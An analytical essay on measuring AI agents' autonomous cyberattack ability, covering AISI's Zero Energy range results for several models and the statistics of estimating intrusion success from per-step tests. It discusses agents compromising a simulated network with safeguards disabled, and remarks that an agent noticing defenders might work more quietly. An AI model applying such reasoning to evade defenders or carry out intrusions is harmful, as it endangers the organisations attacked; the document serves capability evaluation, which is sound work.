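The models also differed in run time and cost, which the completion counts don't measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

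AISI explains that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted route to compromise. The agents received the objective and worked out the steps themselves, partly by doing original security research.

The independence product can't be calculated in advance in such a case, because no list of necessary steps existed for this network before the first successful run. An evaluator can't recover a per-step rate afterwards either, because the same end-to-end results fit different per-step rates depending on the number of necessary steps. For GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, the lowest plausible end-to-end rate is 74%, which corresponds to 97.0% per step if the attack has 10 necessary steps, 99.7% if it has 100 and 99.97% if it has 1,000.

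Testing the steps of one successful run separately would measure the agent's chance of repeating that route but leave out any others it might find.

The strength of the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how many attempts that model had. If it had no completions in five runs, a true rate of up to 52% would be plausible, and if it had none in ten, up to 31%. Suppose its true rate was 10% and GPT-6 Astra's was 72%, the bottom of its interval. If the models differed only in how often they made small independent errors, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate per step would have to be one-seventh of GPT-5.6 Sol's, whatever the number of steps.

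That is possible between two models, but it is at least as plausible that the attack had a bottleneck, something the newer models could do and the older one could not. AISI saw the Astra models doing experimental security research of a kind it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. That sounds more like a new ability than the old ones with fewer mistakes, though one would have to read GPT-5.6 Sol's trajectories to check.

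### What made Zero Energy easier than a real company

Most of the caveats concern missing defences. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. No human or AI defenders responded to alerts. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets, because it did not work well inside the simulation. Credential Guard might have mattered, since the goal came down to recovering an administrator's login secret. The machines had no software updates from September 2026 or later.

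A misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems from the start, which AISI had not intended. They still had no login credentials, but they could skip the outer machines that an intruder should have had to compromise first. The runs therefore measured the probability of success given a position inside the network, leaving out the chain-rule factor for getting inside.

The published rate leaves out the chance of first reaching that internal position, which could be high or low. If an agent got there in half of its attempts and then succeeded 74% to 100% of the time, its end-to-end rate from outside would be 37% to 50%. If it got inside every time, its end-to-end rate would equal the published rate. AISI plans to test both starting positions on the next version of the range.

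The Last Ones has the same gap by design, because AISI gives the agent initial access. None of the completion rates in the first table therefore covers an attack from the open internet all the way to the objective.

The simulated network was also small and entirely on the company's own premises. AISI notes that most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. Real networks have more machines, real users and years of accumulated settings, which could confuse an agent or give it more ways in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the range may be more secure than many live company networks. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

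The institute regards its figures as a lower bound on what the models can do, "a floor, not a ceiling," as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might all improve them. The lower bound applies to the models' abilities under the test's conditions, not to their success rate against real companies, where defenders and the first phase of the attack, both absent from the test, would lower the rate.

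### Small errors and long attacks

A common argument holds that AI agents will fail at nearly every long intrusion because they make a mistake every few dozen steps and long intrusions take hundreds. By this reasoning, an agent with the 96.3% per-step success rate from the April result would complete a 64-step attack 9% of the time and a 160-step attack about once in 400 attempts.

The Zero Energy results are strong evidence against the argument as a general claim. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that ran to completion, although the attack took it a median of nearly two days and it was given no route to follow. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, which took five months to build.

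The argument's arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions are weak. The 96.3% per-step success rate comes from one checkpoint of one model, tested on one list of steps with a token cap. The newer checkpoint's 98.4%, reported a month later, would raise the forecast chance of completing all 160 steps from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 13. The argument also treats each mistake as final, but the Astra models repaired broken tools and continued.

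A defender of the argument could reply that these ranges remove exactly the errors that cannot be undone. That reply has some merit, because nobody responded to alerts on any of the three. In a defended network, the agent would face a risk outside its control that grows the longer it stays inside.

As a rough illustration, suppose defenders have a 5% chance of finding and removing the agent in each hour, and that it would otherwise succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its median of 15.4 hours, would succeed in 45% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, at 42.6 hours, in 11%. A run as fast as the quickest on record would succeed 76% of the time. The 5% is an invented figure, and an agent that detected the defenders might work more quietly and slowly. But two models with the same perfect score on an undefended range could differ fourfold in success rate on a defended one, solely because one is slower.

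Compounding is also still a fair description of how the mid-level models performed. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed most of The Last Ones on most attempts but failed to finish it four times in ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Zero Energy. For models at that level, long attacks were unreliable or out of reach in the autumn of 2026, whether because small errors accumulated or because one step was too hard. These limits are not inherent to long attacks, since the next models to attempt them had no such trouble.

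## Can tests of single steps estimate a success rate too low to observe?

GPT-5.6 Sol finished none of its runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate there could be several percent or one in 10,000. Estimating a rate that low would take thousands of full runs. Tests of single steps seem to avoid this problem, because an agent that almost never finishes an intrusion may still complete each step often enough to measure.

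If an intrusion has ten independent phases and an agent gets through each one half the time, the agent finishes one run in 1,024, or about 0.1%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 full runs to see three successes, which would cost about $260,000 at the $85 that AISI estimated for a long run of Claude Opus 4.6. Testing each phase 20 times would take only 200 short trials, and the product of the measured rates would usually be within a factor of four of the true rate.

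The factor of four comes from adding up the errors on the phases. If a phase has a true rate of p and the evaluator tries it N times, the measured rate has a relative variance of about

(1 − p) / (pN)

which is 0.05 for 20 trials at 50%. The relative variances of independent measurements add, so the product has a relative variance of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71 on a logarithmic scale. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way multiplies or divides the estimate by four. This covers only sampling noise. It leaves out any error from multiplying rates that don't belong together.

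### Two estimators from 2024

Google DeepMind introduced two ways of estimating rare successes in its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests both.

In the milestone method, the evaluator divides a task into ordered milestones, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. The starting state can come from a "golden" solution written by a person, as in DeepMind's tests, or from one of the model's own runs that passed the previous milestone. If the starts come from the model's own runs, each rate is conditional on passing the earlier milestones, and by the chain rule their product is the success rate for the whole task, as long as every successful run passes the milestones in order. Golden starts give standalone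 rates, and multiplying those assumes that the steps are independent.

Expert best-of-N was meant for tasks that a model fails even with milestones. At each turn the model writes N possible continuations, and software ranks them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert takes the first one that would make progress. If the expert takes the continuation in position i, that turn contributes a factor of

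1 / (i(i + 1))

to the estimated success rate. The factor is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over all possible positions these factors add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. But a model whose first suggestion is always good still loses half its estimated success rate at every turn. After ten turns without any real help, the estimate is 1 in 1,024.

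### The estimates against real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods with GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 on ten short tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, such as debugging a script or following puzzles through a set of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones. They did 100 full runs of each task and 100 trials per milestone, starting each trial from a random one of the model's own successful attempts at the previous milestone. For expert best-of-N, they did three runs per task, with 16 continuations at each turn.

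| Task | Right final answer | Every milestone passed as well | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 29% | 27% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
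| **Average of all ten tasks** | **58%** | **46%** | **44%** | **3%** |

The milestone estimate was below the real success rate on all ten tasks, and on seven the real rate lay outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that passed every milestone in order, the success rate lay outside the interval on just one task. Most of the 14-point average gap therefore comes from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone, as an intruder might by finding a second way into a network.

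The agreement in the third and fourth columns is good evidence for the chain rule, but it doesn't test independence, because every start came from a real run. A golden start could still make the estimate too high, because it contains none of the mistakes made in a real run.

Nine of the ten tasks also had success rates of 25% or more, so they provide little evidence about how well the method estimates the rare successes it was designed for. On the one task where success was rare, the model succeeded in 3 of 100 runs, while the milestone method estimated a rate of 0.1%. Even at 0.3%, the upper end of the method's interval, three or more successes would occur in fewer than one in 250 sets of 100 runs.

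Expert best-of-N failed much more badly. In the doubling task, the model only had to submit 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what picking the first choice eight times in a row would give. Højmark and colleagues argue that no better conversion formula could fix the method. Adding trivial turns to an easy task barely changes the success rate but increases the recorded help until the easy task has the same score as a hard one. An intrusion run with hundreds of commands would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

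### How much work step tests save

Højmark and colleagues prove, using the variance formula above, that N trials of every milestone are at least as precise as N full runs. That comparison favours step tests, because N trials of each of 32 steps can be much more work than N full runs, many of which stop early. The table instead counts step attempts, on the assumption that full runs stop at their first failure and that all attempts take the same amount of work.

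| Task | End-to-end rate | Attempts in full runs for each attempt in step tests, at equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 50% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 32 steps at 90% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| 32 steps at 96.3% | 30% | 1.1 |
| 32 steps at 99% | 72% | 1.0 |

Step tests save much work when the end-to-end rate is about one in a thousand and almost none when it is 30%, the rate of the first Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones. The actual saving probably differs from the table's, because a stuck agent can use millions of tokens before a run ends, and building the starting states also takes work.

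A bottleneck also reduces the saving. If nine phases succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 5% of the time, the end-to-end rate is 1.9%. Twenty trials of each phase, 200 in total, estimate that rate only about as precisely as 51 full runs. There is also a 36% chance that the hard phase never succeeds in its 20 trials, which would make the estimated end-to-end rate zero. Giving the hard phase about 120 of the 200 trials would match the precision of nearly 190 full runs, but the evaluator has to know which phase is hard.

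Step tests gain nothing when every trial succeeds. Suppose an agent passes each of 32 steps in 10 trials out of 10, and call the product of its true step rates S. If the trials are independent, the chance of all 320 passes is

p₁¹⁰ × p₂¹⁰ × … × p₃₂¹⁰ = S¹⁰

An agent with an end-to-end success rate of S also has an S¹⁰ chance of completing ten full runs out of ten. Both records therefore give the same one-sided 95% lower bound on S, 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. The bound from full runs holds however the steps depend on one another, but the bound from step tests holds only if the steps are independent and the standalone rates carry over to a real run. Jiang and colleagues built 190 networks from separately tested machines, and 70 of them still had no demonstrated full attack after retries guided by a diagnosis of the failures.

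A Bayesian calculation can give a low end-to-end success rate even when every test passes. DeepMind's version of the milestone method started from a uniform prior on each milestone, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before testing. With that prior, ten passes out of ten on each of 32 steps give an average estimate of 11/12 per step and (11/12)³², or about 6%, end to end. The other calculation supports a rate of at least 74% from the same 320 passes. The difference comes from the prior, which for 32 steps implies an average end-to-end rate of one in four billion before any testing.

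### What a record of failures can support

Splitting a task into steps helps most when the trials fail. On a DeepMind task that involved implementing a research paper, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided trials at each of four milestones. From forty failed full runs, we could conclude with 97.5% confidence only that the success rate was below 8.8%. If the four milestones have equal success rates, ten failures at each give the same 8.8% limit per milestone, which limits the success rate for the full task to 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves that equal rates are the worst case for a single run.

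Their main interest is in what such a record implies about an agent that keeps trying. If each try at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of getting through k milestones within B tries is roughly

- B × p^k, if every failure sends the agent back to the start;
- (Bp)^k / k!, if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

With four milestones, a 1% success rate per try and 100 tries, the chance is about one in a million if failures reset the agent and 1.8% if they don't. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the DeepMind record. The forty failures are enough to certify a total risk of at most 1% over 169 tries if every failure resets the agent, but over only 10 tries if it keeps its progress. (A computer-assisted proof raises the 169 to 185.)

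An intrusion usually falls between these cases. A mistyped command leaves the agent's foothold in place, but an eviction may send it back to the beginning. If a report of step tests doesn't state how much progress a failure loses, the risk from repeated attempts remains uncertain by a large factor. For example, to certify a risk of one in 10,000 over a million tries at four milestones, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if every failure reset the agent, and about 16 million failures and no successes if none did.

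All of these certificates assume that the success rate measured from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's rate in real use, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. A shared cause can violate it by making later steps more likely to succeed after the first one has, as in the earlier coin example, and no number of separate trials would reveal this.

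### Recent comparisons of stages and whole tasks

A few 2025 and 2026 studies report a standalone success rate for one step alongside the result of a longer task. The closest example is *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find a flaw in a program and repair it. Agents were tested on the whole task and also on the repair alone, for which they were given an input that crashed the program and the crash log. The table compares the product of the crash-finding rate and the standalone repair rate with the share of full runs in which the agent found a crash, removed it and kept the program's tests passing.

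| Model and scaffold | Found a crash | Repair alone | Product | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 24.9% | 82.3% | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 18.1% | 77.4% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 9.3% | 68.9% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 30.2% | 58.5% | 17.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 29.6% | 77.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |

The product of the step rates is fairly accurate here, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The comparison assumes that both tests judged repairs by the same standard. It is also an easy test, because each calculation uses only one standalone rate. For Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, the conditional repair rate was about a quarter below the standalone one. The same shortfall at each of ten steps would make the product sixteen times too high.

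The starting states differed as well. In well over half of the successful full runs in every row, the benchmark's reference input still caused a crash after the agent's repair, so the agent had apparently found and fixed a different flaw from the one in the repair-only test. The same problem arises in an intrusion whenever an agent reaches the next phase through a machine the evaluator didn't expect.

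Stage tests can also mislead simply because their scores aren't success rates. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on separate stages of penetration testing and also ran whole attacks on 12 scenarios. The average scores for the five stages were 0.29, 0.55, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.60, which multiply to 0.6%. Using the best model's score at each stage raises the product to only about 4%, yet the paper's pipeline of the same stages succeeded in 31% of full runs. The first stage's score measures how closely a model's list of weaknesses matches an expert's, but an attack may need only one entry on that list. Because scores like this give partial credit, their product isn't the probability that an attack succeeds.

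Extrapolating from single steps can work when the steps have similar error rates. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated a system's success rate per step from a random subset of steps before attempting a full disk-moving puzzle. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew, so a sample of steps was a good guide to the rest. The steps of an intrusion are uneven, so the same extrapolation is unsafe there.

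### Designing a test that can check its own product

A better design combines the two kinds of test. The evaluator makes a set of full runs and saves the network and the agent's record at each checkpoint. New trials then start from three versions of the same checkpoint: the saved network with the agent's own record, the saved network with a fresh agent, and a network prepared by hand with a fresh agent. A difference in results between the first two shows the effect of the agent's memory, including its mistaken beliefs, and a difference between the last two shows what the preparation got wrong.

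Step tests also have to give the agent the same starting information it would have in a real run, because a test that names the flaw may measure a success rate the agent would never reach there. Kimi-K3, the strongest model Jiang and colleagues tested, completed 55.7% of attacks when the evaluators told it which flaw each machine had, but 15.4% when it knew only the entry address and the objective.

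Small samples reveal only large differences. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 trials of each version, while about 20 are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 50%. Real runs also provide few starting states for testing the late phases of an attack. If each phase has a 50% success rate, only about three of 100 runs get past the fifth phase, and twenty trials started from those three states share whatever accidents occurred in the original runs.

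Rare-event sampling, which Højmark and colleagues recommended, estimates very low success rates by copying the most advanced runs at each stage and continuing from the copies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a form of it to a model's internal activations and reports fewer estimates of exactly zero. To use the method on a cyber range, the evaluator would also have to copy the network. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

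Checkpoints also show whether a full run tested the step of interest. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a security task in which an agent had to find a value, complete several other actions and then reuse the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 5 of 15 runs. It found the value in only six runs, including those five, so the other nine did not test its memory.

They then tested their explanation in 92 copies of the environment. In each copy, one run received a short hint about which services used which protocol, and another received a message of the same length with no useful content. In the 87 usable pairs, the hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect, and finding the value no longer reliably predicted success. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a bottleneck,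 or the step rates around it, will be the same for another model without testing again.

Evaluators should also record whether the task was still possible at the end of each trial. If they reset the network after each failed step test, they will miss terminal failures unless they check for them first, for instance by letting a more capable agent continue from the damaged state. They should report the number of terminal failures and tries for each phase so that readers can estimate the highest success rate that unlimited retries could achieve.

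The evaluator can then check the product of the per-phase rates against observed results over stretches short enough that successes are common. With ten phases at 50% each, the product predicts that 12.5% of full runs will get through the first three, so the observed share in 100 runs should fall between about 6% and 19%. Runs started from a saved state at the fourth phase can test the next three in the same way. If the prediction fails over three phases, there is no reason to trust it over ten. If it holds on every stretch, the 0.1% estimate has more support, though it is still an extrapolation.
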